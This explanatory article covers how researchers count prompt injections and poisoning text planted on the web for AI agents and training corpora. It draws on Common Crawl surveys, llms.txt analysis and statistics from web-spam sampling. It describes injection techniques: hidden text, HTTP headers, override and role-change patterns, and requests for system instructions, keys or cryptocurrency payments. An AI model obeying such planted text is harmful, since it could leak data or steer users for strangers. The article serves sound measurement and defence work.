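# Measuring How Much Web Text Is Planted for AI Agents and Training Data

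## What counts as text planted for AI systems

Text planted for AI systems is writing that someone puts on a web page to change what a language model does. It may be an instruction, such as a line telling any AI program that opens the page to recommend a particular shop, or an article full of claims that its author hopes a future model will learn. Researchers showed in 2023 that planted instructions can work, and the first web-scale counts of them appeared in 2026. Every such count depends on which text qualifies and what unit it is counted in, and both choices can change the result a great deal.

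### Two routes from a page to a model

Web text reaches a language model in two ways. The first is through a browsing agent, a program built on a language model that fetches web pages and can act on what it reads. When the agent opens a page while working on a user's task, it adds the page's text to the model's input, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request. The second way is through a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies in an archive. A developer filters the archive and adds what remains to a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which developers first train a language model.

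Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described an attack along the first route and named it indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that once an application retrieves documents, a stranger with no direct access to it can write part of the prompt by placing instructions in material it is likely to fetch. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, writing prompts to get around a model's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools, test applications of their own and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the open page, and instructions on the page took effect even when the human visitor could not see them.

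*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to how applications assemble their input. They put the developer's instructions and outside text in one natural-language context, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between the two. An indirect prompt injection is any instruction placed in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Emails can also carry these injections, but a survey of the web will not find the ones in emails.

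A poisoned document belongs to the second route. Someone places it so that a model trained on it will behave as they want. It does not have to contain an instruction. For example, a page of false claims about a company qualifies if its author meant a model to learn them.

Much of the raw material for the second route comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away copies of web pages. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A host is one web server name, which may serve a single page or millions. For each crawl, researchers can download the full server responses, a file of metadata, or plain text extracted from the pages. The nonprofit cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and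 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The archive therefore serves here as both a sample of the pages an agent might open and a source of training data. The sample is partial; for instance, it contains little social media.

Planted text can reach an AI agent without reaching a training corpus. Khodayari and colleagues found about half of their injections in HTTP headers, the few lines of technical information that a web server sends ahead of each page. An agent that receives the full response also receives the headers, but a corpus built from Common Crawl's extracted text does not contain them.

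The two routes also call for different counts. An injection can succeed on a single visit if a user's agent opens the one page that carries a payment instruction, even if two billion other pages are clean. The risk depends on how often agents open such pages and what their users have allowed them to do. Poisoning depends on how many planted documents survive the developer's filtering and end up in training. Finding out how many it takes requires training experiments and can't be done by counting live web pages.

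### What the planted text is for

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use injections for data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated answers and denial of service. The injections since found on the web are more mixed, and many are not criminal. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 of them by apparent purpose, using half of one Common Crawl archive and two search engines for internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan.

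| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because the reviewers could give one injection several labels.

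Publishers write much of the text planted for AI systems as a defence. Some site owners forbid AI systems to reuse personal details, and others assert copyright. A more active defence is bot detection, where a form or forum page includes an instruction for any AI reader to use a certain word in its reply, so that replies from machines can be identified. Planted text can also be promotional. This includes product recommendations, demands for citation and, in 48 cases, lines that promote a job candidate to automated screening software.

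Google's 2026 survey of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild*, reports a similar range of purposes but does not publish counts for each. It adds two categories that the table lacks: harmless pranks, such as a hidden line that changes an assistant's tone of voice, and helpful guidance, such as relevant context that a site owner wants AI summaries to include. Google also found a small number of attempts at data theft, one of which was clearly a website author's experiment, and several sites with commands to delete the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed. The security company Zscaler has since found more direct attempts at theft, in which hidden text on websites is meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

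These labels describe the effect requested in the text, and the motive can only be guessed. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and most of it consists of requests for garbage output, including text long enough to fill a model's context window. Google found a page that lures AI readers to an endless stream of text, and classed it as deterring agents. The mechanism is much the same, and perhaps the motive is too, since Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the central setting for injections is the conflict between content owners and automated data collection. The 58% of injections classed as attempts to disrupt AI systems therefore do not necessarily come from criminals.

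### Cases that are hard to classify

Pages about prompt injection are the hardest to classify. Research papers, tutorials and security articles quote injections to explain them, and Google found that such material made up most of what a naive search returned. Khodayari and colleagues therefore counted a match only if it functions as an instruction to an automated model, rather than as description, quotation or explanation. Only about half of their matches met this criterion. The rule suits a count of planted text but works less well for a count of hazardous text, because a quoted injection and a live one may have identical wording, and whether an agent treats them differently has to be tested.

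Polite requests raise a different problem because they vary in how strongly they steer the AI. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, a proposed convention for giving AI readers a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) graded 584,107 of these files. Mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, appeared in 3,793 of them. Another 102 were promotional, with instructions such as to always recommend the site's product. Ten matched the patterns of classic injections, and Common Crawl's staff read those ten and judged four to be genuine. One of the four contained a request for the reader to become a catgirl, and another was a security researcher's clearly labelled trap.

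The rate is about 7 files per million under the strictest definition and about 6,500 per million if mild steering counts. The strict figure seems better for this kind of file because its purpose is to advise AI readers, so a request to start with certain pages hardly counts as planted. The same request would be more suspect if it were hidden from human visitors on an ordinary web page.

Some promotional text gives no command. About 2.5% of the llms.txt files, close to 15,000, belong to domains advertised for sale, and Common Crawl describes the standard text in the largest group of them as a sales pitch aimed at a language model. The promotional grade contains only 102 files, so it evidently leaves these out. Leaving them out is defensible when measuring injection, but much less clearly so when measuring poisoning, since a model can learn from a claim as easily as from an order. Only the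 author's purpose separates a poisoned document from an ordinary false or partisan one, and that purpose is seldom stated on the page.

### Units and denominators

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that contains planted text. A prevalence figure therefore needs a definition of planted text, a unit and a denominator. A poor choice of unit or denominator can distort the figure as much as a poor definition.

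An imaginary gardening shop has a website with 1,000 pages on one host. The owner adds one line for AI readers to the footer, so it appears once on every page. A crawler stores all 1,000 pages as part of a crawl covering 2 billion pages on 40 million hosts. That month, a company records 10 million page visits, including 50 by AI agents to the shop's pages. A model developer later filters the crawl and removes near-identical pages, leaving 40 of the shop's pages, footer included, in a corpus of 500 million documents.

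| Unit | Count | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (one occurrence of the line) | 1,000 | no natural one | none |
| Page | 1,000 | 2 billion pages | 0.5 per million |
| Host | 1 | 40 million hosts | 0.025 per million |
| Visit | 50 | 10 million visits | 5 per million |
| Document in the corpus | 40 | 500 million documents | 0.08 per million |

All of these figures are correct, and the largest share is 200 times the smallest. Small changes would also affect some figures and not others. If the owner repeated the line at the top of each page, the number of instances would double but the other counts would not change. If the developer's software stripped footers, the document count would fall to zero, but agents would still read the line.

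The published data contain cases nearly as lopsided. Khodayari and colleagues grouped their injections into templates, which are wordings that recur with small changes. One template, a request for a story, occurs on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string without end, occurs on fewer pages (1,019) but about 500 times as many hosts (1,018). A third template occurs 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host.

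Whether to count hosts or pages depends on who placed the text. Khodayari and colleagues prefer to count hosts when the site's operator placed it, because one change to a server can affect thousands of pages. They consider page counts a useful complement when outsiders placed it, as with job advertisements on a recruitment site, because each page may have its own author. In their Common Crawl data, operators account for 9,731 injections on 179 hosts, and outsiders for 2,124 on 25. Neither unit measures exposure, since a host may be a personal site that no agent ever opens. Most of the records that would show what agents open belong to the companies that run the agents or monitor network traffic.

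The count and the denominator of a rate have to come from the same source. Khodayari and colleagues read about half of the crawl described in Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), and found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages and 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly 8 pages and 11 hosts per million. Dividing by the whole crawl's 2.61 billion pages would cut the page rate by more than half. Their abstract could lead readers to a worse error, because it gives the 11,700 pages found across Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan beside the 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl alone. They searched Censys and Shodan directly for the suspicious phrases, so those two sources supplied matches but no total to divide by. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by Common Crawl's 24.8 million would give about 82 per million, seven times the rate found in Common Crawl alone.

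## Hand-labelled samples of the web: how spam was measured

The surest way to match a count to its denominator is to draw pages at random from a known collection, have people read each one, and report the share that qualifies. Researchers did this for web spam in the 2000s. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) defines web spam as pages that exist only to mislead search engines into sending users to certain sites. Web spam is the closest precedent for text planted for AI systems because it too is written for a machine. It was also common enough that a sample of a few hundred pages could give a usable estimate.

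### The spam samples

Fetterly and colleagues at Microsoft sampled pages from two crawls. BeSoft Solutions' *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), which summarises their paper, gives the figures. One crawl downloaded 150 million addresses repeatedly between November 2002 and February 2003. The researchers inspected 751 of its pages by hand and judged 61 (8.1%) to be spam, with a margin of error of 1.95 percentage points at 95% confidence. The other crawl covered 429 million pages between July and September 2002. They inspected 535 of those and found 37 (6.9%) to be spam.

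The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of pages read. With p = 0.081 and n = 751, the margin is 0.0195, or 1.95 percentage points. For the 535 pages it is about 2.2 points, so the two estimates are compatible with a single underlying rate. The formula does not include the size of the crawl, so a random sample of 751 pages gives about the same precision for a crawl of 150 million pages as for one of 150,000.

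Two years later, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) published a larger study, *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*. They started from 105 million pages that the crawler of MSN Search, then Microsoft's search engine, had collected in August 2004. About 54% were in English. The researchers drew 17,168 of the English pages uniformly at random, inspected every one and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The same formula gives a margin of error of only half a percentage point.

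They also drew separate samples by domain and by language. About 70% of pages under .biz were spam and about 35% under .us, while the .edu sample contained none. Among the five most common languages, French had the highest share, at about 25%, followed by German at about 22%. The overall spam rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of domains and languages in the crawl, so the difference between 8.1% and 13.8% is poor evidence that spam grew between 2003 and 2004. The two figures come from different crawls, and the later one covers only English.

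Hand labels on a random sample can also be used to test an automatic detector, because they show which spam pages it misses. The best detector from Ntoulas and colleagues found 86.2% of the spam pages (its recall), and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam (its precision). Checking only flagged pages can measure precision but not recall.

*A Reference Collection for Web Spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) describes *WEBSPAM-UK2006*, a collection that labels hosts instead of pages. The Laboratory of Web Algorithmics at the University of Milan downloaded a large set of .uk pages in May 2006, and volunteers followed written guidelines to judge hosts as spam or not. The creators published the labels with the pages and the links between them, so other researchers could test their detectors on the same material. A spam share computed from this collection would describe hosts in one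 national domain, and it would not be comparable with Microsoft's page shares.

### Agreement between labellers

The margins above account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels. Volunteers will sometimes disagree about whether a site is spam or just an aggressive shop. The usual check is to have two people label some of the same items and count how often they agree.

Raw agreement overstates how reliably people label pages when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each label 13.8% of pages spam at random, they will both choose "spam" on 1.9% of pages and "clean" on 74.3%, so they will agree on 76% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.76)/(1 −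 0.76), or about 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The problem is extreme with planted instructions. If only a few pages in a million carry one, two people who call every page clean will agree every time. Agreement is informative only on a set in which both answers are common, such as pages that a phrase search has already flagged. Khodayari and colleagues checked consistency on such a set of 31,206 matches, about half of which turned out to be real injections. Two reviewers labelled separate parts of the set, then the researchers cross-checked 200 random entries from each reviewer and settled disagreements by discussion. This tests the labels on flagged pages, but doesn't show how many injections the search missed.

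### Why nobody has a uniform sample of the web

A random sample of a crawl is only as representative as the crawl itself. Ntoulas and colleagues acknowledged that the MSN crawler favoured well-connected, important pages and had already discarded some spam. They argued that their figures were still useful because search engines rank such pages highly and the earlier filtering made 13.8% a conservative estimate. That argument is reasonable for the spam that search users encounter, but it does not make 13.8% a measure of spam's share of the whole web.

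That larger share is hard to obtain because no list of all web pages exists. In *On near-uniform URL sampling*, Henzinger, Heydon and colleagues (2000) pointed out that it is even unclear which pages should count, because many are behind company firewalls and sites that build pages in response to queries can produce an infinite number of them. They limited themselves to public, static pages reachable by links, and asked how to pick one at random.

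Their method starts with a random walk, in which a crawler repeatedly follows a random link from the current page and occasionally jumps to a page it has already seen. Such a walk reaches heavily linked pages far more often than obscure ones. The bias has a known form, however. If a page X is to end up in the sample, the walk must first reach it and the researcher must then select it from the pages reached:

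Pr(X is sampled) = Pr(X is crawled) × Pr(X is selected, given that it is crawled)

For a fairly short walk of L steps, the first factor is roughly L × R(X). R(X) is the page's PageRank, a measure of importance equal to the share of steps that an endless walk of this kind would spend on the page. If the researcher selects each crawled page with a probability proportional to 1/R(X), R(X) cancels out when the two factors are multiplied, and every page has about the same chance of entering the sample.

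But R(X) has to be estimated from the walk itself, so a page seen once in 10,000 steps appears to have a share of 1 in 10,000, even if its true share is 1 in 2 million. The correction for that page is then 200 times too weak. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on an artificial web of 10 million pages, where they knew the right answer. The correction brought the sample closer to uniform than a plain draw from the crawled pages, but pages with few incoming links remained under-represented.

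Sampling from a search engine's index avoids some of this, since the index is a finite list. Outsiders cannot see the list, so they have to send random queries and pick pages from the results. Henzinger and colleagues noted that this favours long pages, which match more queries. A researcher can correct for this by drawing queries from a fixed pool and counting how many queries in the pool each page matches. A page that matches 400 is then kept one time in 400, and a page that matches 20 is kept one time in 20. The researcher also has to adjust for engines showing only the top results for each query. Even with a perfect correction, the sample covers only one company's index, and that company has already tried to remove spam from it.

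Another approach is to try random IP addresses, which finds servers whether or not anything links to them. This works better for sampling hosts than pages, because the number of pages per host varies so widely. It may matter more for planted instructions than it did for spam, because a spammer gains nothing from a page that search engines cannot find. Khodayari and colleagues used Censys and Shodan, which find servers mainly by scanning addresses, and found injections on 1,757 hosts beyond the 285 in their Common Crawl data. These results don't give a rate, but they suggest that many injections sit on servers that a link-following crawler seldom reaches.

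### Sample sizes for rare text

Suppose a researcher wants to measure injections in Common Crawl the way spam was measured, by labelling a sample of pages by hand. Khodayari and colleagues estimated from a phrase search that about 8 pages per million contain injections. At that rate, the researcher would have to read roughly 1.2 million pages to expect ten with injections. For spam, at a rate of 13.8%, 73 pages would be enough. At half a minute per page, the injection sample would take one person about 10,000 hours, or five working years.

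Finding ten injections would still give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 per million. For rare events, precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits, and the relative margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. The 61 spam pages in the first Microsoft sample give the spam rate to within about 25%. Estimating the injection rate to within 10% would take about 384 hits, which means sampling some 48 million pages.

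A smaller sample would probably contain no injections, but it would still put an upper limit on how common they are. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three. If a share p of all pages carries an injection, the chance that n random pages are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty.

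| Random pages read | Expected injections at 8 per million | Chance of finding none | 95% upper bound if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 751 | 0.006 | 99.4% | about 4,000 per million |
| 17,168 | 0.14 | 87% | 175 per million |
| 375,000 | 3 | 5% | 8 per million |
| 1,250,000 | 10 | below 0.01% | 2.4 per million |

A labelling effort as large as that of Ntoulas and colleagues would thus most likely find nothing, and would rule out only rates more than 20 times the one already reported. It is also hard to check a phrase search for misses. If someone read 10,000 random pages that the search had not flagged and found them all clean, the upper bound on the miss rate would, by the same rule, be 300 per million. Across 1.2 billion pages, that allows up to 360,000 missed pages, compared with the 9,676 found.

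The rule holds only if the reader recognises every injection in the sample. Spam labellers could judge pages in a browser, but someone looking for injections that way would miss most of them, because about 70% of those Khodayari and colleagues found are in parts of the response that a browser does not display. If readers catch only 30%, the bound rises from 3/n to 10/n. To catch the rest, labellers would have to read the page's source code and HTTP headers, which takes far longer than half a minute.

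Software could do most of the reading. Khodayari and colleagues ruled out machine-learning detectors as too expensive for 1.2 billion pages, but a random sample of 1.25 million is about a thousandth of that. The best spam detector of Ntoulas and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean pages. If an injection detector had the same error rates, it would flag about 16,800 clean pages in the sample and catch eight or nine of the ten injections. People would then have to check about as many pages as that team labelled in 2006, a large but feasible job. The miss rate would be hard to estimate, because that requires a set of known injections that resembles the unknown ones, and the sets available so far come mostly from searches for familiar wording.

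With the same error rates, the detector would be useless for finding injections unless people checked the pages it flagged. Nine in ten of the pages it flagged as spam were spam, but fewer than one in a thousand of the pages it flagged for injections would contain one, because injections are much rarer than spam.

### Hidden text, then and now

Many of the techniques for planting text aimed at AI systems come from web spam. Ntoulas and colleagues described how some search engines used parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata, and how spammers filled those parts with popular search terms. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions for AI systems in the same places. In August 2026 Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, compared today's hidden prompts with the white-on-white text that site owners used to deceive search engines 25 years earlier. That technique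 is still in use. Khodayari and colleagues count 2,397 injections in text that contrasts little with its background, although their threshold also includes some grey text that people can read.

Prompt injections in job applications are the closest parallel to early web spam. Search Engine Journal reports a study in which Mohan Zhang and co-authors analysed 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden prompt injections in roughly 1%. More than 90% of these contained no explicit instruction, only blocks of text dense with keywords, which search engineers in 2004 would have called keyword stuffing. If an injection has to contain an instruction, the rate falls below 0.1%. A team could still label a random sample by hand under either definition, since a sample expected to contain ten injections would need about 1,000 resumes under the broad definition and somewhat more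 than 10,000 under the strict one. Injections are too rare on the web as a whole for random sampling to work, but it remains a good method for narrower populations where they are more common.

Spam and injections differ more in what a labeller has to judge. A spam page is spam as a whole. Ntoulas and colleagues describe their example as useless to a human reader, and a person can often see that at a glance. An injection may be a single line on an otherwise ordinary and useful page, so a labeller has to find it before judging it.

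The statistical methods used to find spam are also less suited to finding planted text, because one added sentence barely changes a page's length, vocabulary or links. Fetterly and colleagues looked for pages whose links, wording or rate of change were far from the norm, and found that these outliers were very likely to be spam. The method worked because software had generated many of the spam pages in bulk. The amount of hidden material on a page is also a poor guide. When Ntoulas and colleagues compared the visible words on each page with its total size, pages with a larger visible share were more likely to be spam, apparently because spammers spent little effort on layout.

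The effects of hidden keywords were also easier to observe than those of hidden instructions. Keywords were meant to raise a page's position in search results, which anyone could check by running the query, so spam researchers could treat a high-ranking spam page as a success for its author. Any effect of a hidden instruction appears in one model's response to one user, and can vary with the model and how the software prepares the page. Finding an instruction on a page is much weaker evidence of success, because it may never have changed an answer.

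## Searches of web archives for known injection phrases

A random sample would have to cover more than a million pages to find ten injections. For the two large surveys published in April 2026, researchers instead searched an archive for phrases that injections often contain, then checked only the pages that matched. This method can cover a billion pages, but it finds only injections whose wording someone has thought to look for. Khodayari and colleagues published full counts at each step, while Google ran a similar search but published almost no numbers.

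### The search

Khodayari and colleagues used pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl. They assigned its files in turn to 50 parallel processes and stopped each process at 25 million URLs. In about four weeks, they collected about half the crawl, or roughly 200 tebibytes of uncompressed data. Each process read the files at the front of its queue, so the sample represents the whole crawl only if the order of the files is unrelated to their content. That seems likely, but they do not test it.

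The researchers searched this material for indicators, which are known phrases that mark a page for closer checking. They started with phrases from research papers, industry reports, blog posts and public demonstrations of attacks. Most of these follow a few patterns, such as telling a model to drop its earlier instructions, giving it a new role, or asking it to reveal what is in its input. The researchers collected alternative wordings for each part of a pattern and combined them to generate new phrases. For example, a pattern with ten verbs, eight adjectives and ten nouns yields 800 phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 3,963 phrases.

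The researchers used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search for all 3,963 phrases in a single pass through the 200 tebibytes of text, instead of making a separate pass for each phrase. The algorithm first merges the phrases into a tree, in which phrases that begin the same way share a branch. It then reads the text one character at a time and moves down the tree as long as the characters match. When one doesn't match, the algorithm jumps to the place in the tree that corresponds to the longest piece of recent text that could still be the start of a phrase, so it never rereads text. The running time depends almost entirely on the length of the text, so adding phrases takes little extra computing time, but each added phrase can bring in more false matches for people to sort out.

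### Quotations, tutorials and other false matches

The search produced 27,860 matches in the Common Crawl data. Many were on pages that quote injections to explain them. Such pages also dominated Google's early results, and Google gives the example of a GitHub page that collects injections for researchers.

A page can also both discuss injections and address AI systems. An article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many malicious injections. It also has a directive near the top for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not follow the commands quoted further down. The quotations would be false positives in a count of planted text. The directive is a real instruction to a machine, openly labelled and protective, so it would qualify under Khodayari and colleagues' rule if its wording matched an indicator. A single verdict for the whole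 page would therefore misclassify either the quotations or the directive.

Khodayari and colleagues therefore judged individual matches. For each match, they stored the matched phrase, 1,000 characters of surrounding text, its position in the server's response and the element that contained it. They grouped matches that were identical in all these respects. This lets a reviewer judge a line once even if a shop repeats it in the footer of 1,000 pages.

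The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header as deliberate because such phrases have no place in standard web protocols. For the rest, they read a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common false positives, which were mainly tutorials, code examples and documentation. They gave matches the same label if they shared surrounding HTML tags, URL parameters and website topic. For matches that were still undecided, they opened representative pages from each site in a browser. They prioritized matches that seemed hidden, then reviewed the remaining ones individually.

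The paper reports manual validation of all matches, but the reviewers did not read every match separately. Copying labels is probably the weakest step. If two security websites used the same tag for the same phrase, one to quote an injection and the other to plant one, both would get the same label. The cross-check of 200 entries from each reviewer should catch this error if it happens often. However, the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed, so readers can't estimate the error rate or calculate a kappa.

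Khodayari and colleagues accepted all the header matches without reading them, and these make up 5,408 of the confirmed instances in Common Crawl. They call this rule conservative, but accepting matches unread is more generous than checking them. Their findings do support the rule, because all the matches were in non-standard fields whose names refer to AI, language models, bots or a particular AI company. It is hard to see why a server would send an override phrase in such a field unless someone meant a machine to read it. Whether each match is an injection depends partly on the definition. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined headers from 217 million responses and found 7,959 sites that address AI agents, but counted only 30 injection attempts among them.

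### The counts

| Common Crawl data | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | not applicable | 1.2 billion | 24.8 million |
| Matched an indicator | 27,860 | 20,350 | 999 |
| Confirmed as injections | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Confirmed share of matches | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Confirmed per million searched | not applicable | 8.1 | 11.5 |

About one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 carried a confirmed injection. Of the raw phrase matches, 43% were confirmed injections. Excluding the headers accepted by rule, the share falls to about 30% (6,667 of 22,452), which is the better guide for searches of ordinary page text.

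False matches inflate host counts more than page counts, so host counts need checking even more. Counting the raw matches would have overstated the number of pages by a factor of 2.1 and the number of hosts by a factor of 3.5. The false matches are spread thinly across hundreds of websites that each have an article or two about prompt injection, whereas sites that plant instructions often repeat them on many pages.

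The page rate also rests on fewer than 9,676 independent cases, because the confirmed injections average 42 per host. The 1,463 pages with requests for a story come from two hosts, and are equal to about 15% of all the affected pages in Common Crawl. If those two sites had been in the half of the crawl that the researchers didn't read, the rate would have been closer to 7 pages per million than 8. The host rate depends less on any one site, but it depends on how much of each site the crawler saved. A host counts as affected if any of its saved pages has an injection, so reading the other half of the crawl could reveal injections on hosts that now count as clean.

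The Censys and Shodan results cannot be used to calculate these rates because the researchers retrieved only records that contained an indicator. They confirmed 2,771 of the 2,805 Censys records and all 541 Shodan records, so treating these results as prevalence would give implausible rates of 99% and 100%.

The Censys and Shodan records widen the description of what injections look like, and they differ considerably from the crawl. Affected hosts in Common Crawl have an average of 34 affected pages each, compared with about one for those from Censys and Shodan. False positives were also rare. About three quarters of the confirmed records are headers, which were accepted by rule, but nearly all the others passed too, perhaps because an address scan mostly reaches a server's front page, while tutorials tend to be deeper in a site.

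Most of the paper's descriptive results refer to the combined set of 15,387 injections from all three sources, and the proportions in which the sources are mixed are arbitrary. Common Crawl supplies 78% of the injections but only 14% of the hosts, so any percentage of hosts mainly describes those found through Censys and Shodan.

### Purposes and targets

To sort the injections by purpose, Khodayari and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped texts with similar numbers, and two researchers labelled the groups by hand.

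In the smaller categories, a large count can come from very few sites. The 542 injections that demand citation come from only two hosts. The 502 that demand positive reviews are the most widespread, coming from 85 hosts. Product or content promotion has about twice as many injections, 1,040, but they come from 35 hosts. Another 598 injections are traps that ask an AI visitor to reveal itself, for instance by contacting a particular address, and they appear on just 41 pages.

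Among injections meant to protect data, Khodayari and colleagues found those about personal information on 1,501 hosts and those about copyright on 357, although the total numbers of injections were similar (2,141 and 2,051). They infer that many different sites protect personal information, while larger content providers assert copyright. But Common Crawl has only 285 affected hosts, so at least 1,216 of the 1,501 must come from Censys and Shodan. The difference may reflect which servers an address scan reaches more than how publishers behave.

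The same labelling covered the kind of AI system each group of texts seems to address. Most are aimed at crawlers and data scrapers, and a smaller group at AI search. The 13 requests for confidential data, nine for the system's own instructions and four for secrets such as access keys, are aimed mainly at customer-support agents. Such requests are rare, but a support agent may be able to open customer records, so one successful injection could do more harm than thousands that spoil a summary.

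### Placement and visibility

Of the injections, 7,887 (51%) are in response headers, 7,216 (47%) are in response bodies, and the remaining 284 are in files that describe a whole site, such as site maps. Within the bodies, the largest group is in ordinary HTML elements, which normally contain text for human readers. Another large group is in structured data, which site owners include for search engines and which browsers do not show. Several hundred more are in code comments and page metadata.

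Headers contain injections on 80% of affected hosts, largely because of a single message. One header field accounts for 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts, and the template asking for a fixed string to be repeated endlessly accounts for 1,023 on 1,018. These counts are so close that they almost certainly reflect the same text, sent by about a thousand servers that may share an operator or a piece of software. That message therefore appears on half of all affected hosts. Among the other hosts, roughly 60% have an injection in a header.

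The best-known descriptive result is that 87% of the injections are invisible to human visitors. The researchers could determine the visibility of text in headers, comments, metadata and structured data without opening the page. For text in ordinary HTML elements, they loaded the pages in an automated browser in January 2026, waited 30 seconds and examined how each passage was displayed.

| Visibility to a human visitor | Injections | Share |
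|---|---|---|
| In a part of the response that browsers do not display | 10,779 | 70% |
| In the page's HTML elements, but concealed | 2,703 | 18% |
| In the page's HTML elements and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Text gone or page unreachable by January 2026 | 1,669 | 11% |

The 87% is a share of all injections, including those whose visibility nobody could establish three months later. Of the rest, more than 98% are invisible. Some text may have been wrongly classified as concealed. The contrast test catches legible grey text, and a test for text outside the visible part of the window might catch passages that a visitor would reach by scrolling. These errors would affect only the second row, and even if every injection in that row were visible, 70% of the total would still be invisible.

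An injection that is invisible to readers is not necessarily deceptive. A site owner who wants to tell crawlers not to reuse a biography has good reason to put the message in a header or a comment, where machines can read it and it doesn't bother people. The 2,703 injections hidden in ordinary page text, about one in six, are more suspicious because whoever wrote them used a place meant for human readers and then hid the text from them.

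Affected sites also tend to be obscure. Khodayari and colleagues compared the domains with Tranco, a research ranking of websites by popularity, and found that injection rates were low among the top 10,000 domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. The exceptions were job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, where rates were raised even among some popular sites. If agents mostly open popular pages, they will encounter injections less often than the rate of 8 per million pages implies. Recruitment tools that read job sites could be an exception.

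### Reuse of the same wording

To measure how much of this text is copied, Khodayari and colleagues converted every injection to lower case, removed the punctuation and replaced numbers and arbitrary strings with placeholders. They then grouped texts whose main words overlapped by more than 75%. This reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates. The 54 most common templates cover 95% of the injections, and 144 templates occur only once. The most common, a request for random numbers instead of an answer, accounts for 3,504 injections on 373 hosts.

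Khodayari and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is moving from one-off experiments to routine use, but note that their data show no coordination. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint went further and took templates shared across several domains as a sign of organised tooling.

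A wording may recur because many site owners copied it from one another, or because one owner put it on every page of a site. Four of the ten most common templates occur on a single host each, and together they account for 2,811 injections. Only two of the ten occur on more than 100 hosts. One is the request for random numbers, which does look like a phrase that people pass around. The other is the message that about a thousand servers send in the same header, which a shared operator or shared software would explain just as well. There is real evidence of a shared practice, but most of it comes from these two wordings.

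The search method also makes the wording of injections look more uniform than it is, because it finds injections that contain phrases already on the list. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections try to replace the model's current task outright, but overriding instructions is one of the patterns from which they built the list. Most of the injections in the hireEZ resumes, for example, had no explicit instruction for such a search to match. Khodayari and colleagues say that their results describe the injections they detected and do not rule out subtler ones. They suggest that defenders could gain a lot by concentrating on the common templates. A filter for 54 templates would stop 95% of the injections in this collection, but it might stop a much smaller share of those that the search missed.

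### Google's scan

Google's researchers chose Common Crawl because it is easy to use and lets others repeat the work. They searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. If they read the snapshots in full, each scan was about twice the size of the one by Khodayari and colleagues.

Their filter had three stages. They first matched pages against popular injection phrases. Google's language model Gemini then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the document's narrative or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results. The first stage leaves only a small fraction of pages for the language model, which would be very expensive to run over billions of them. The narrative check is well suited to recognizing educational pages, because a quoted injection fits naturally into an article about injections but looks odd on a page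 about plumbing.

Unlike keyword rules, a detector built on a language model may itself be open to prompt injection, as Khodayari and colleagues point out. If a passage manipulated the classifier into labeling it harmless, the count would miss the kind of injection that works. Google's human reviewers would catch this only if they also read passages that Gemini had labeled harmless, and the post mentions review of the classified results without specifying which ones. The post also gives no precision or recall for any stage.

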